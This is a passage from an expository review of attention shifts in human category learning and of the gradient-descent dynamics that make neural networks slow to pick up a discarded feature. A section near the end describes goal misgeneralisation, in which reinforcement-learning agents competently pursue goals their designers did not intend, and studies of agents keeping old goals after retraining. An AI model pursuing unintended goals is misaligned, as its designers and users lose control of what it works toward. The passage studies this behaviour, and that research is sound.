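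After each trial, the model changes both kinds of number:

change in wⱼ = rate₁ × (answer − output) × sⱼ

change in αᵢ = −rate₂ × (answer − output) × Σⱼ wⱼ sⱼ c |xᵢ − hⱼᵢ|

Suppose a stored example differs from the current insect in its antennae. If the example pushes the output in the wrong direction, the second rule raises attention to antennae, which makes the two less similar and reduces the error. If the example pushes the output in the right direction, the rule lowers attention to antennae.

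These equations also show why the model can be slow to recover when the antennae begin to determine the category. Its first mistake might be to classify a round-winged insect with short antennae as good. All the stored round-winged insects contribute to that wrong answer. Half of them differ from this insect in antennae and half differ in body pattern, so the mistake raises attention to both features equally instead of favouring the antennae.

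Until the model's attention to antennae has grown, insects with long and short antennae activate almost the same stored examples. Learning that a round-winged insect with long antennae is good also makes the model treat one with short antennae as good, and correcting the next mistake largely undoes the change. The weights of the stored examples can't separate without some attention to antennae, but that attention grows fastest after they have separated. Recovery therefore tends to begin slowly and then speed up.

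Kruschke derives both learning rules in *ALCOVE*, a model of how people learn by shifting attention, by gradient descent on squared error. Ordinary neural networks use the same method in *backpropagation*, the standard way of working out the gradient for each weight in a network with internal layers. ALCOVE differs from these networks in the structure being trained. It has one adjustable gate per feature and a fixed set of stored examples, whereas an ordinary network can change the weights on all its connections.

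Kruschke also notes that a backpropagation network with adjustable attention on its inputs and fixed connections to its internal layer behaves much like one version of ALCOVE. Löwe and colleagues' more recent network also puts a learned gate on each input. The success of psychological attention models therefore suggests that gradient descent behaves more like a person when the network can adjust its attention to each whole feature separately. It is not evidence that people avoid gradient-like learning.

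Some later models change attention in two steps. In Kruschke's RASHNL, feedback shifts attention rapidly, and a separate rule determines how much of that shift carries over to the next trial. A learner could therefore attend to an insect's antennae after a mistake but neglect them again on the next insect. His EXIT model also learns different patterns of attention for different combinations of cues, so a person could ignore a symptom when it appears with one set of symptoms but use it when it appears with another.

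### Which relevance shifts are harder

The old rule fails more often after a reversal than after a shift to another feature, which makes the two hard to compare. In 1996, Kruschke published an experiment with a better-matched comparison. It began with a rule that used two of three features. In the insect example, insects with round wings and long antennae would be good, as would those with pointed wings and short antennae. The other combinations would be bad, and body pattern would not matter.

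After learning this rule, some people switched to a rule based only on a previously relevant feature, such as wings. Others switched to a rule based only on body pattern, which had been irrelevant. In both cases, exactly four of the eight insects changed category, while the pictures and possible answers stayed the same. No single feature had predicted the answer in the first phase, because half the insects with round wings were good, as were half of those with long antennae and half of those with a striped body. People therefore had no old link between any one feature and the answer that could help or hinder them.

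People found the shift to a previously relevant feature much easier than the shift to a previously irrelevant one. Kruschke attributes this to learned attention, since people had been attending to wings and antennae and ignoring body pattern. ALCOVE robustly reproduced the advantage. RASHNL presumably would too, but as of 2009 nobody had run that simulation.

Models without learned attention do not easily account for this result. One such model uses the Rescorla-Wagner rule to learn about single features and all their combinations, at rates that do not depend on which features are involved. It can learn the task's first rule, but it treats the three features symmetrically and each shift changes four labels in an equivalent pattern, so both shifts should be equally hard for it to learn. An example-based model that gives fixed, equal attention to every feature makes the same prediction.

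The evidence against plain backpropagation is less direct. *Human Category Learning* showed that a standard version does not attend selectively to features as people do, whereas ALCOVE does. In one task, people categorized rectangles that varied in height and in the position of a line inside them. They learned much faster when one feature determined the category than when they had to combine both, and so did ALCOVE. These results concern learning a first rule, so they do not establish what backpropagation would do after a shift.

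An ordinary network with internal layers might well have more difficulty with the shift to body pattern. After its first training, those layers could carry information about wings and antennae but little about body pattern. Rubruck and colleagues' explanation of slow recovery depends on this kind of loss. Difficulty in switching to an ignored feature would then be too general to identify the mechanism, even if it rules out models that treat all features alike.

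Other psychologists have simulated shift learning without a separate attention mechanism. They suggested that adults perform differently from preschool children because adults spontaneously overtrain, in effect continuing to practise an answer after they have learned it. Their networks reproduced several of the age differences in reversals and other shifts. Overtraining is a useful alternative to the idea that young children attend more broadly, but it does not explain why adults look away from irrelevant features.

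### Focusing and filtering

A person may rely on one feature because its influence has grown, the influence of the others has shrunk, or both. Gao, Turner and Sloutsky (2024), in *The Role of Attention in Category Representation*, call increased processing of relevant features *focusing* and suppression of less relevant ones *filtering*. After a relevance shift, someone who has only focused can still use the other features, because they were not suppressed.

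ALCOVE changes attention only in response to error. Galdo, Weichart and colleagues (2022), in *The quest for simplicity in human learning*, proposed that people also try to save time and effort, and added two filtering mechanisms to this kind of model. One is a penalty on attention, known in statistics as LASSO, which pushes small amounts of attention to zero and so limits the number of features the learner uses. The other is competition, in which growing attention to one feature holds back attention to the rest. Leaving out the learning rate, the change in attention to a feature is roughly

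push from its own error − β × pushes on the other features − λ

where β is the strength of competition and λ is the size of the penalty.

The penalty can make learned inattention persist even after the ignored feature becomes useful. Suppose attention to antennae is zero and wings predict the answer almost perfectly. If antennae also begin to predict the answer, the remaining errors will push attention towards them only weakly. As long as that push is smaller than λ, attention stays at zero, however many trials follow. Without the penalty, even small pushes would eventually add up. This could help explain why people sometimes miss a useful feature for hundreds of trials while their existing rule keeps working.

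Gao and colleagues tested these ideas with a version of the Flurp and Jalet task. In the first two experiments, instructions and feedback emphasised the one feature that always predicted the category, while the other six predicted it less reliably. After training, participants saw one creature for 150 milliseconds, then classified a second as quickly as possible. In the first experiment, they took an average of 518 milliseconds when the two creatures shared the most reliable feature and 562 when they did not. Sharing more of the other features made no detectable difference.

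The second experiment added a memory test. Participants remembered the decisive feature much better than the others, but their memory for the others was still well above chance. In both experiments, people could also use the others to classify creatures when a new form replaced the decisive feature. They had therefore stored some information about features that had no visible effect on their speed. Gao and colleagues conclude that people actively suppressed these features when the decisive one was available.

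In the third experiment, the training emphasised overall similarity instead. Participants now remembered all the features about equally well, and sharing the decisive feature no longer made them faster. The models fitted to each person's responses showed a similar contrast:

| Training | People whose best-fitting model included filtering |
|---|---|
| One decisive feature | 18 of 26 |
| One decisive feature, with memory test | 24 of 28 |
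| Overall similarity | 6 of 26 |

Removing focusing from the model made it fit worse for all but one person in each of the first two experiments, and for 20 of 26 people in the third.

This is good evidence that selective training changes how strongly people process features they could still use. It is weaker evidence about relevance shifts, because the decisive feature never changed and, in the first two experiments, the instructions told people which feature it was. The experiments also don't show how hard it is to reverse suppression. Weichart, Unger and colleagues note that people who have optimised their attention often fail to adjust it after a sudden change. Filtering would explain that failure if suppression lasts beyond the task that caused it.

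The memory results suggest that a person who suppresses a feature may still have stored it, so a hint or an obvious failure could bring it back into use. But a trained network whose internal layers no longer carry the feature would have to learn to represent it again through further training.

### Two levels of learning

Models of average performance cannot explain why some people adapt easily to a relevance shift and others never do. Talwar, Cormack and colleagues (2024) studied these differences in *A hierarchical reinforcement learning model explains individual differences in attentional set shifting*, using a computerised task similar to the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test and two online samples of 731 and 762 people.

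On each trial, a person chose one of two pictures and learned whether the choice was correct. Most pictures combined white lines with a pink shape. The task had nine stages, and a person moved to the next one after six correct choices in a row. In the first sample, a particular line pattern was correct in stages 1 to 7. In stage 8, new pictures appeared and a shape became correct instead. In the second sample, shapes were correct first and lines second. Anyone who needed more than 50 trials on a stage failed the task.

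The simplest model that Talwar and colleagues fitted learns a weight W for each line pattern and each shape. It adds the weights to get the value V of a picture:

V(picture) = W(line) + W(shape)

After feedback, both weights change in proportion to the difference between the result and V. Rescorla and Wagner's rule uses the same kind of shared error. But when new pictures arrive, all the new weights start at zero, so the model carries over nothing about the relevance of lines. It should make as many mistakes after a shift to a new line pattern as after a shift to a new shape, whereas people typically make more after a shift to the other dimension.

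A second level solves this problem by learning about lines and shapes as whole dimensions. With attention a to lines, the value becomes

V(picture) = a × W(line) + (1 − a) × W(shape)

where a lies between 0 and 1. Attention to lines can carry over to patterns the person has never seen, which helps when lines still decide. It becomes a handicap when shapes take over.

Suppose a has reached 0.95 and the person has already learned the right shape, with a weight of 1 against 0 for the wrong one. If the line weights are equal, the two pictures differ in value by only 0.05. If the model's setting for how consistently a person picks the better option is 5, the person picks the right picture only about 56% of the time, compared with about 92% if attention were split equally. A learner could therefore know which shape is correct and still make little use of that knowledge.

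Talwar and colleagues estimated the model's settings from each person's sequence of choices. This is more informative than counting errors, because several processes can produce the same number of mistakes. One person might have a strong attentional bias towards the first dimension and another might learn slowly, and the two would probably need different kinds of help. Talwar and colleagues conclude that a hierarchical model explains the differences between individuals in this task.

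Their model is much simpler than EXIT, which critics say has too many adjustable parameters. It covers only a choice between two dimensions, whereas the insect example has three.

### One set of attention weights or several

In ALCOVE and many related models, each feature has a single attention strength that serves every outcome. Dome (2026), in *Why Shared Attention Vectors Fail*, argues that this breaks down when a learner has to predict several outcomes at once. (A *vector* is just the list of attention strengths.)

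Suppose that a person has to predict whether an insect is poisonous, whether it bites and whether it can fly. Antennae might be useful only for predicting bites. A model with shared attention adds together the changes that all three predictions call for:

∂L/∂gᵢ = Σₖ ∂Lₖ/∂gᵢ

Here gᵢ is attention to feature i, Lₖ is the error on outcome k, and L is the total error. The gradient ∂L/∂gᵢ is how fast the total error changes as attention to feature i increases.

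This sum can go wrong in two ways. If antennae are unhelpful for most outcomes, it can lower attention to them until it reaches zero, even though they are essential for one outcome. If one outcome contributes an increase in attention and another a decrease, the two can cancel and leave attention unchanged.

The Dome model stores a separate attention strength for each pair of feature and outcome, rather than one for each feature. Attention to antennae when predicting bites can then rise without affecting the prediction of poison.

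Dome compared the two arrangements in three simulations, each with three stimuli made from four features. In the simplest, each stimulus led to one of three outcomes. Shared attention fell to zero for every feature, including two that each identified a single stimulus. Separate attention stayed above zero for 8 of the 12 feature-outcome pairs. Trying many step sizes for the attention updates did not prevent shared attention from collapsing.

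The mathematical problem is real, but Dome did not fit either version to human data, so these simulations do not show that shared attention fails to fit human behaviour. The simulations also trained the links between features and outcomes before adjusting attention, whereas a person would normally learn both together. EXIT, a model that Dome criticises, has closely matched human choices in blocking experiments with several possible diseases, but only one disease was correct for each patient, so these experiments may not have created enough conflict to expose the problem.

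An experiment could test whether people share attention across outcomes or have separate attention for each. Participants would first learn to judge whether insects are good, with antennae irrelevant, and then learn to predict whether the same insects bite, with antennae as the deciding feature. If attention is shared, they should keep ignoring antennae and learn the second task more slowly than someone who had never learned to ignore them. If it is separate, they should learn just as quickly.

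## Why gradient descent is slow to recover a discarded feature

When a feature that a network has ignored starts to predict the answer, gradient descent can be slow to pick it up for two reasons. The weights that carry the feature may be so small that each update barely changes them, or the network may already be right so often that it has few errors to learn from. After a relevance shift, the old feature no longer predicts the answer and the network makes more errors, so only the first reason still applies.

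### A single layer of weights

The algebra is simplest for a network that outputs a plain number instead of a probability. Suppose the correct output is +1 for good insects and −1 for bad ones, and that it has just begun to equal the antennae value x for every insect. The network's prediction includes a term u × x, where u is the effect of antennae, and training should bring u to 1. The other features vary independently of antennae, so on average they do not affect how u changes.

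In a one-layer network, u is a single weight, and each update changes it on average by

change in u = learning rate × (1 − u)

Each update moves the weight u toward 1 by a fixed proportion of the remaining error, 1 − u. A weight at zero therefore gets the largest correction, however long the feature was irrelevant. If one unit of time is 1 divided by the learning rate (100 updates at a learning rate of 0.01), u reaches 0.9 in about 2.3 units, whether it starts at 0.01 or at 0.000001.

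### When the effect is a product of weights

In a network with an internal layer, a feature has to pass through at least two weights. Let g be the gate that sets how much of the antennae value the first layer passes on, and w the weight that the second layer gives to what it receives. The effect of antennae is now the product u = g × w, and the updates are

change in w = learning rate × (1 − u) × g

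change in g = learning rate × (1 − u) × w

The second layer receives g × x instead of x, so the correction to w is proportional to g. The effect of g on the output is scaled by w, so the correction to g is proportional to w. If both are near zero, both corrections are small, and g and w grow slowly.

When g and w change slightly, their product changes by about g × (change in w) + w × (change in g). Substituting the two updates gives learning rate × (g² + w²) × (1 − u). If g and w are equal, g² + w² is just 2u, and the rate at which u changes per unit of time is

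du/dt = 2u(1 − u)

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) derived a general form of this equation for *deep linear networks*, which have several layers of weights but no other processing between them. The effect of antennae grows about 50 times more slowly than in the one-layer model at u = 0.01, and about 500,000 times more slowly at u = 0.000001.

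The equation also gives the total time u takes to reach 0.9. The ratio u/(1 − u) grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4, in each unit of time, and it equals 9 when u is 0.9. If u starts at 0.01, the ratio must grow 891-fold, which takes about 3.4 units. If u starts at 0.000001, the ratio must grow nine-million-fold, which takes about 8.0 units, including 5.8 for u to reach 0.1.

Saxe and colleagues have a similar equation for deeper networks, in which growth near zero is slower still. With all of a feature's weights equal, the times to reach 0.9 are:

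| Layers of weights | From u = 0.01 | From u = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Two | 3.4 | 8.0 |
| Three | 4.6 | 100 |

Depth slows training only a little when the product of the layers' weights starts out large. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks of 3 to 100 layers to recognise handwritten digits, using a starting strength of 0.001 and the best learning rate for each depth. Training time levelled off as they added layers. They conclude that the delay from depth depends on how weak the associations are at the start.

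After the switch in the insect example, the network also has to stop using wings, whose effect should fall from 1 to 0. In the one-layer model, antennae become the stronger feature after 0.7 units of time. In the two-layer model, this takes 1.7 units if the effect of antennae starts at 0.01, and 5.7 if it starts at 0.000001. Until then, accuracy stays at 50% because the network follows wings whenever the two features disagree, and afterward it jumps to 100%.

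By the time of that late jump, the effect of wings has already fallen to about 0.08. The network has lost most of its reliance on wings, but it still sorts by them because no other feature has a stronger effect. A network can therefore keep giving its old answers even when it relies only weakly on the old feature.

### How a feature's weights become small

The same algebra makes gradient descent slow to discard a feature. If antennae once had an effect of 1 and then stopped mattering, the two-layer equation becomes du/dt = −2u². The effect falls to 0.01 in about 50 units of time but takes about 500,000 to reach 0.000001. A feature that a network has used should therefore remain fairly easy to recover, unless something else shrinks its weights.

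*Weight decay*, a common addition to training, shrinks the weights for an unused feature because it reduces every weight by a small proportion at each update. If a feature's strength is the product of two weights and each shrinks by 1% per unit of time, the strength of an unused feature falls from 0.01 to 0.000001 in about 460 units. A network may also begin training with very small weights and never enlarge those for an unused feature such as antennae.

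Long training can itself remove features that a network has learned. *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning* (Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi, 2026) analyses this in very wide two-layer networks, where the first layer adjusts quickly and the second slowly. Whether the network loses a feature depends on the direction of the slow changes. Larger starting weights in the second layer make this less likely.

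Recovery speed also depends on which of the two weights has shrunk. Saxe and colleagues showed that g² − w² stays constant during this kind of training. If g is zero but w is still 1, the correction to g is as large as in a one-layer model, and u reaches 0.9 in about 1.5 units of time. Slow recovery requires both weights to be small. If both are exactly zero, neither changes, which resembles the problem of dormant units in networks that have trained for a long time.

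### Gradient starvation

As in blocking, a network can fail to learn a useful feature because another feature has left almost no error to correct. This is called *gradient starvation*, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which showed that features present in most examples of a class can slow the learning of rarer ones.

This happens in the error-free variant of the insect example, where antennae begin to match wings. In the network that outputs a probability, the error on each insect is 0.5 at the start of training, then falls to 0.018 when the weight on wings reaches 4 and to 0.0003 when it reaches 8.

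Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, demonstrated the effect with two classes of points on a flat surface. At first, no straight line could separate the classes, and a network with 500 internal units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Then they shifted the points slightly, so that a vertical line could barely separate the classes. The network now used almost only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to some of the points. Longer training did not restore the curved boundary, nor did several standard remedies, including weight decay and a different optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes).

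*Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks* defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified network with two classes and two features of unequal strength, provided that the training examples couple the features. The proof treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights, which is approximately true of extremely wide networks. In such a network, as in the one-layer model, a weight's gradient is not multiplied by other weights that might have shrunk. So starvation can occur without the slow growth that comes from multiplying small weights.

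Pezeshki and colleagues also proposed a remedy, *spectral decoupling*, which penalises large outputs instead of large weights. This prevents the network from becoming extremely confident, so some error remains that learning other features can reduce. With this penalty, the network still learned a curved boundary after the points were shifted.

Gradient starvation affects only features that already predict something. During the first 200 trials of the original insect example, antennae have no relation to the answer, so there is nothing about them to learn and starvation does not occur. Spectral decoupling would therefore not prepare the network for the switch that follows, though it could help in the error-free variant.

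### What changes when the old feature fails

Gradient starvation ends almost at once when wings stop predicting the answer. With a weight of 4 on wings, the network has an error of about 0.98 on the half of the insects it now misclassifies and 0.02 on the rest. The average error is 0.5, so the gradient on the antennae weight is as large as it was at the start of training. In a one-layer network, nothing else keeps the network from learning to use antennae.

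The error has returned, but the weights are still small. In a two-layer network, the gradient for w is proportional to g and the gradient for g is proportional to w, so both weights grow slowly at first, as the product equation describes. Earlier starvation can slow recovery further, because it may have kept the weights for antennae from growing while antennae were already useful.

Some starvation also remains when the old feature fails only partly. Suppose wings still give the right label for 95% of insects, and antennae for all of them. Before antennae have any effect, the network settles on 95% confidence in the wing rule. The average push toward antennae is then 0.095, about a fifth of what it would be if the network were guessing. So a slight drop in an old feature's accuracy can leave a network slow to learn a better feature, even if the better feature's weights are not small.

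### Learning the simplest patterns first

Both effects depend on which features a network learns early. Gradient training tends to learn simple predictive patterns before complex ones, a tendency called *simplicity bias*. Deep linear networks first learn the pattern most strongly related to the answer.

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) studies a network that learns the properties of living things, for example that a canary can fly and an oak has bark. The paper breaks the relation between items and properties into independent patterns, each with a strength s. The distinction between animals and plants is a stronger pattern than the distinction between birds and fish because it explains more properties.

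In a network with two layers of weights, the time needed to learn a pattern is roughly inversely proportional to the pattern's strength. If two patterns have strengths 1 and 0.5, and the learned strength of each starts at 0.000001, the network learns 90% of the stronger one in 8.0 units of time and 90% of the weaker one in 15.3. A one-layer network learns 90% of each in 2.3 units. The two-layer network therefore learns in stages, with long periods of little progress between sudden improvements.

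During these stages, the network can become worse on particular questions while its total error falls, which never happens in one-layer networks. In the network that Saxe and colleagues analysed, the output for "salmon can fly" temporarily rose because the network had learned what animals have in common before it learned to separate birds from fish.

The flat periods occur near *saddles*. A saddle is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but the error could still fall, like the top of a mountain pass. The point g = w = 0 is a saddle, and the product equation starts slowly because the weights leave this point slowly. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) describes how training from small weights moves along nearly flat stretches, and the error drops sharply whenever the network learns a new pattern. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle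 Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the randomness of training on small batches does not fundamentally change this course.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) extended the idea beyond linear networks in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. They measure simplicity by the number of units a network needs to produce its current answers. A unit can be a neuron, an image filter or an attention head (one of the parallel parts of an attention layer). They proved that each point where a small network stops learning corresponds to a stopping point in any larger network of the same type. Training can then move from one such point to the next, bringing one or a few more units into use each time.

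This can happen in two ways. In linear networks, all the units first align with the strongest pattern in the data. In some other networks, including a simplified form of attention layer, one unit gets ahead because it started with slightly larger weights. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the equation dv/dt = v², under which larger weights grow disproportionately fast. If two weights start at 0.02 and 0.01, the second is only about 0.02 when the first reaches 1.

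The theory also predicts when the stages should disappear. Large random starting weights shorten the flat periods, and in linear networks, equally strong patterns eliminate the flat periods between stages. Adding units makes little difference in linear networks but speeds up learning in the simplified attention layer. Networks whose units use the tanh function, a smooth S-shaped curve, probably do not learn in these stages in general. The analysis of how training moves between saddles covers only two-layer networks, although similar stages appeared in simulations of many deeper ones.

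Some cases of simplicity bias don't depend on saddles. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) trained a standard image classifier on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which the background usually matches the type of bird. They recorded the classifier's responses to whole pictures of land birds on land, to the birds alone and to the backgrounds alone. The response to the background settled much sooner than the response to the bird.

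Their theorem gives a condition for this order in a network whose output is linear in its weights. Let α be the share of pictures in which the background matches the bird. The network learns the background first if

strength of background × (2α − 1) > strength of bird

When the background matches the bird in 95% of pictures, it needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the bird for the network to learn it first. At 75%, it must be more than twice as strong. Early in training, the network's expected loss on the mismatched pictures is higher than if it were guessing. The theorem doesn't specify what "strength" means for a real picture, so it explains the order in which networks learn the two features in Waterbirds but doesn't predict it in advance.

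### A shortcut beside a harder rule

In nonlinear networks, a shortcut feature can suppress a harder but more reliable rule for the whole of training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved this for one carefully defined task. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples.)

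Each example has d features, each equal to +1 or −1. The answer follows the XOR rule: it is +1 if the first two features differ and −1 if they are the same, so neither feature predicts the answer on its own. The third feature is the shortcut, which equals the answer in all but a small share λ of examples. The remaining features are noise. In insect terms, the first two features are wings and antennae, and the shortcut is body pattern.

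The network has two layers of weights, and its internal units are ReLUs, which pass on their input if it is positive and otherwise output zero. Training uses new examples at every step. The proof divides it into three phases:

- In the very short first phase, each unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as that unit's output weight, so that the two reinforce each other.
- In the next phase, which is also short, the shortcut weights grow exponentially. The XOR weights can grow exponentially as well, but the initial push on them is smaller by a factor of about √d, or 100 if there are 10,000 features. By the end of this phase the network's answers depend almost entirely on the shortcut.
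- In the last phase, which takes up most of training, the network is right about nearly all examples. The shortcut weights grow more slowly, and growth of the XOR weights becomes exponentially small.

The theorem describes the network after it has trained long enough that it would have learned XOR without the shortcut. As the number of features increases, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% on the exceptions. A network that had learned nothing would get half the exceptions right.

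This result requires an almost perfect shortcut, one whose share of exceptions shrinks faster than 1/log d as the number of features d grows. The shortcut's early lead does not depend on this condition. LaBonte and Muthukumar need it only for the last phase, where it keeps the exceptions from becoming influential enough to push the shortcut weights back down.

With a fixed share of exceptions, the shortcut weights stop growing once the network's confidence in the shortcut matches how often the shortcut is right. The exceptions still produce errors, which can train the XOR weights, but this is very slow when exceptions are rare. LaBonte and Muthukumar calculated how long it takes in an idealised version with a single unit. If the XOR weight starts at 0.001, their formula implies that it overtakes the shortcut after about 18 units of time when 10% of examples are exceptions, 84 units when 1%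 are, and 570 units when 0.1% are.

The paper gives no full proof for this case, but its simulations with 100 features agree with the calculation. When exceptions were common enough, some units switched to the XOR rule while others kept responding to the shortcut, and the network eventually classified both kinds of examples correctly.

The theorem suggests how two such networks would differ if the shortcut suddenly failed, although it does not cover a relevance shift. A network that had seen enough exceptions would already have units for XOR and would mainly need to weaken the shortcut, while a network trained with an almost perfect shortcut would have XOR weights not much larger than at the start of training.

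That second network might also learn slowly at first, even after its errors return. To compute XOR, a ReLU unit has to switch on or off according to the first two features. When its shortcut weight is very large, the shortcut alone decides whether the unit is on. Changes in the first two features then have only an additive effect, which cannot express XOR. The network would probably have to reduce its shortcut weights before it could learn XOR at a normal rate.

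### What the theory leaves out

Most of this mathematics describes training on fixed data. It explains how some weights become large and others small. To model a relevance shift, a reader has to solve the equations again, starting from those weights. This is straightforward for the product equation, as the insect example showed. The LaBonte-Muthukumar proof is harder to extend because it assumes random starting weights, only two layers, and one shortcut competing with one rule.

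*From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) solves the equations of two-layer linear networks for several kinds of changing task, including a reversal. When the answers for wings swap, the effect of wings has to go from 1 to −1. This effect is the product of g and w. If g and w start out equal, they stay equal, so their product is a square and cannot be negative. The effect therefore only falls toward zero, and in theory the network unlearns the old rule without ever learning the new one.

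In simulations, small rounding errors eventually let such networks escape, but only after a very long delay. A difference between the weights also prevents the failure. When g² − w² = 0.01, the effect of wings in the product equation goes from 1 to −0.9 in about 6.7 units of time. The same change takes about 16 units when the difference is 0.000001, and 3.0 in a one-layer model. As the difference becomes very large, the network behaves more like a one-layer model, which learns all features at about the same speed. Dominé and colleagues also found that linear networks adapted faster to a new task after one layer's weights were made much larger than the other's.

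A network that changes its internal layers less may also cope better with changing data. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) reports that changing these layers extensively improved performance on fixed data but not on a sequence of different tasks. The best amount of change was larger when the tasks were more similar. These results reflect both how well the network learned new tasks and how much it forgot old ones, so they do not isolate the recovery of a discarded feature.

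The delays in the table could also greatly overstate those of a network trained with Adam, a widely used optimizer. The product equation assumes plain gradient descent, where a tiny gradient produces a tiny step. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a measure of its recent size, so a small but steady gradient can still produce a full step. If each step is about 0.001, two weights of 0.001 would reach 1 in roughly a thousand steps, and starting them at 0.1 would save only about a hundred. Noisy gradients would weaken this advantage.

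A better optimizer does not remove every obstacle, though. In *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, Zhang and Liu (2026) trained small ReLU networks on a task with many irrelevant inputs. On the hardest examples, accuracy stayed close to 50% with all twenty optimizer settings they tried, including versions of Adam. When they kept the irrelevant inputs but froze the first-layer weights attached to them, accuracy rose to around 70% with each of the three main optimizers. Hiding those inputs after ordinary training did not help, so the damage had occurred while the network was adapting to them.

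## Experiments on networks trained through a change of feature

A network that keeps training should stop relying on a feature once doing so causes errors. Experiments on image classifiers and maze-running agents partly support this, but in many of them the old feature never causes errors because it is absent from the second stage of training. The network therefore cannot learn that the feature no longer works.

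### When the old feature disappears

In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022), Salman, Jain and colleagues added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A network trained on these pictures came to treat the square as a sign of a dog. They then *fine-tuned* the network, which means they continued its training on other data, here image collections without the square. Adding the square to test pictures afterwards turned right answers into wrong ones more often in this network than in networks whose first training had not included the square. The effect was weaker, but still present, when all the layers could change during fine-tuning rather than only the last one.

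The formula for a one-layer network explains why. Each weight changes in proportion to the value of its feature. A feature that never appears has a value of zero, so its weight stays the same however long training lasts. In deeper networks, features share weights, so learning about other things can disturb the response to the square, which may be why training all the layers weakened it.

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) measured how strongly a network can still rely on a feature after fine-tuning on data without it. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and added a box to 60% of the training pictures, at a position that indicated the class. Then they fine-tuned the network on 2,500 pictures without boxes. With a medium learning rate, it classified 76% of ordinary test pictures correctly, but only 24% when a box appeared at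 a random position. When they kept the box and swapped the photograph underneath, 83% of the network's answers still matched the class the box indicated.

Networks did not always keep relying on the box. In a separate experiment with 100 passes through box-free data, a large learning rate made networks ignore it. Networks also changed their behaviour if every picture in the first stage had contained a box, because they had learned nothing useful about the photographs themselves and had to find a new way to classify them.

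Like Anna in the bee task, a network in these experiments gets no evidence against its old rule, but this is because of the pictures the experimenters chose rather than its own behaviour. Its reliance on the square or the box is therefore persistence only in a weak sense.

### When the old feature stays but stops predicting

Salman and colleagues also tested a version where the yellow square appeared at random in second-stage pictures of every class, so that relying on it caused errors. Fine-tuning all the layers removed this reliance, but fine-tuning only the last layer left some of it, presumably because the frozen layers still mixed the square with information that the last layer needed.

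The result for full fine-tuning is evidence against lasting persistence, but it doesn't show how quickly the network recovers, because Salman and colleagues measured reliance only at the end of fine-tuning. They had also changed the classes, so the network had to learn new answers regardless of how it treated the square.

They found a similar problem with a natural feature. They trained a network to judge whether faces were old or young, on pictures in which most of the men were old and most of the women young. They then retrained its last layer on equal numbers of men and women, balanced for age, but the network still tended to classify men as old. However, Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, report that fairly small changes to the finetuning data can remove inherited biases of this kind, often with almost no loss of performance.

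### Goal misgeneralisation

In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent uses rewards to learn which actions to take. Sometimes the rewards in training fit both the intended goal and an unintended one. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent acts competently in unfamiliar situations but pursues a goal that its designers did not intend. An agent rewarded for reaching red crosses might later head for crosses of any colour.

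*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that an agent can pursue the wrong goal and still earn close to the highest possible average reward when training rarely includes situations that separate that goal from the intended one. The paper proves that an agent avoids this if its training minimises the largest expected shortfall from the best achievable reward, instead of maximising the average reward. In experiments, this training reduced goal misgeneralisation but did not always prevent it.

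Goal misgeneralisation can occur without a relevance shift. But a shift adds another possible cause, because an agent may keep an old goal through later training on a new one.

### Agents trained on one goal and then another

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this possibility with agents in mazes. Each maze was an 8-by-8 grid containing a black, red or blue goal object shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring. The agent saw the maze as an image. It earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other move, and each attempt lasted at most 200 moves.

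Twelve agents each learned to reach one of the twelve possible objects. Brown and Young then made eight copies of each agent and trained every copy on a different red or black object. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. The main analysis covers these 108 agents, 12 trained in one stage and 96 in two. Another 190 agents, for a total of 298, trained in at least one stage with a distractor, a second object that had no effect on the reward.

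Brown and Young tested what each agent would pursue by putting it in mazes with two objects and recording which one it reached first, if either. They combined four colours and six shapes to make 24 objects, including one colour and two shapes that had never belonged to a goal. Each agent ran 100 mazes for each of the 276 possible pairs.

They summarised the choices with Elo scores, the system used for rating chess players. If objects A and B have scores V(A) and V(B), the chance that the agent picks A over B is

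1 / (1 + 10^(−(V(A) − V(B)) / 400))

An object with a 400-point lead should win ten times as often as it loses. The scores can describe an agent only if its preferences are consistent, so they would not fit one that usually chose crosses over rings, rings over pluses and pluses over crosses. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the held-out pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even though their training had never required them to choose between these objects.

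A feature's value is the average score of all objects that have it. Among agents trained on a single goal, shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest.

Values from the first stage persisted through the second. An agent that trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, unlike an agent that had trained only on red crosses. To check whether this was general, Brown and Young compared agents whose first goal alone had included a feature with agents whose training differed only in that feature. Agents valued the feature much more if it had been part of their first goal.

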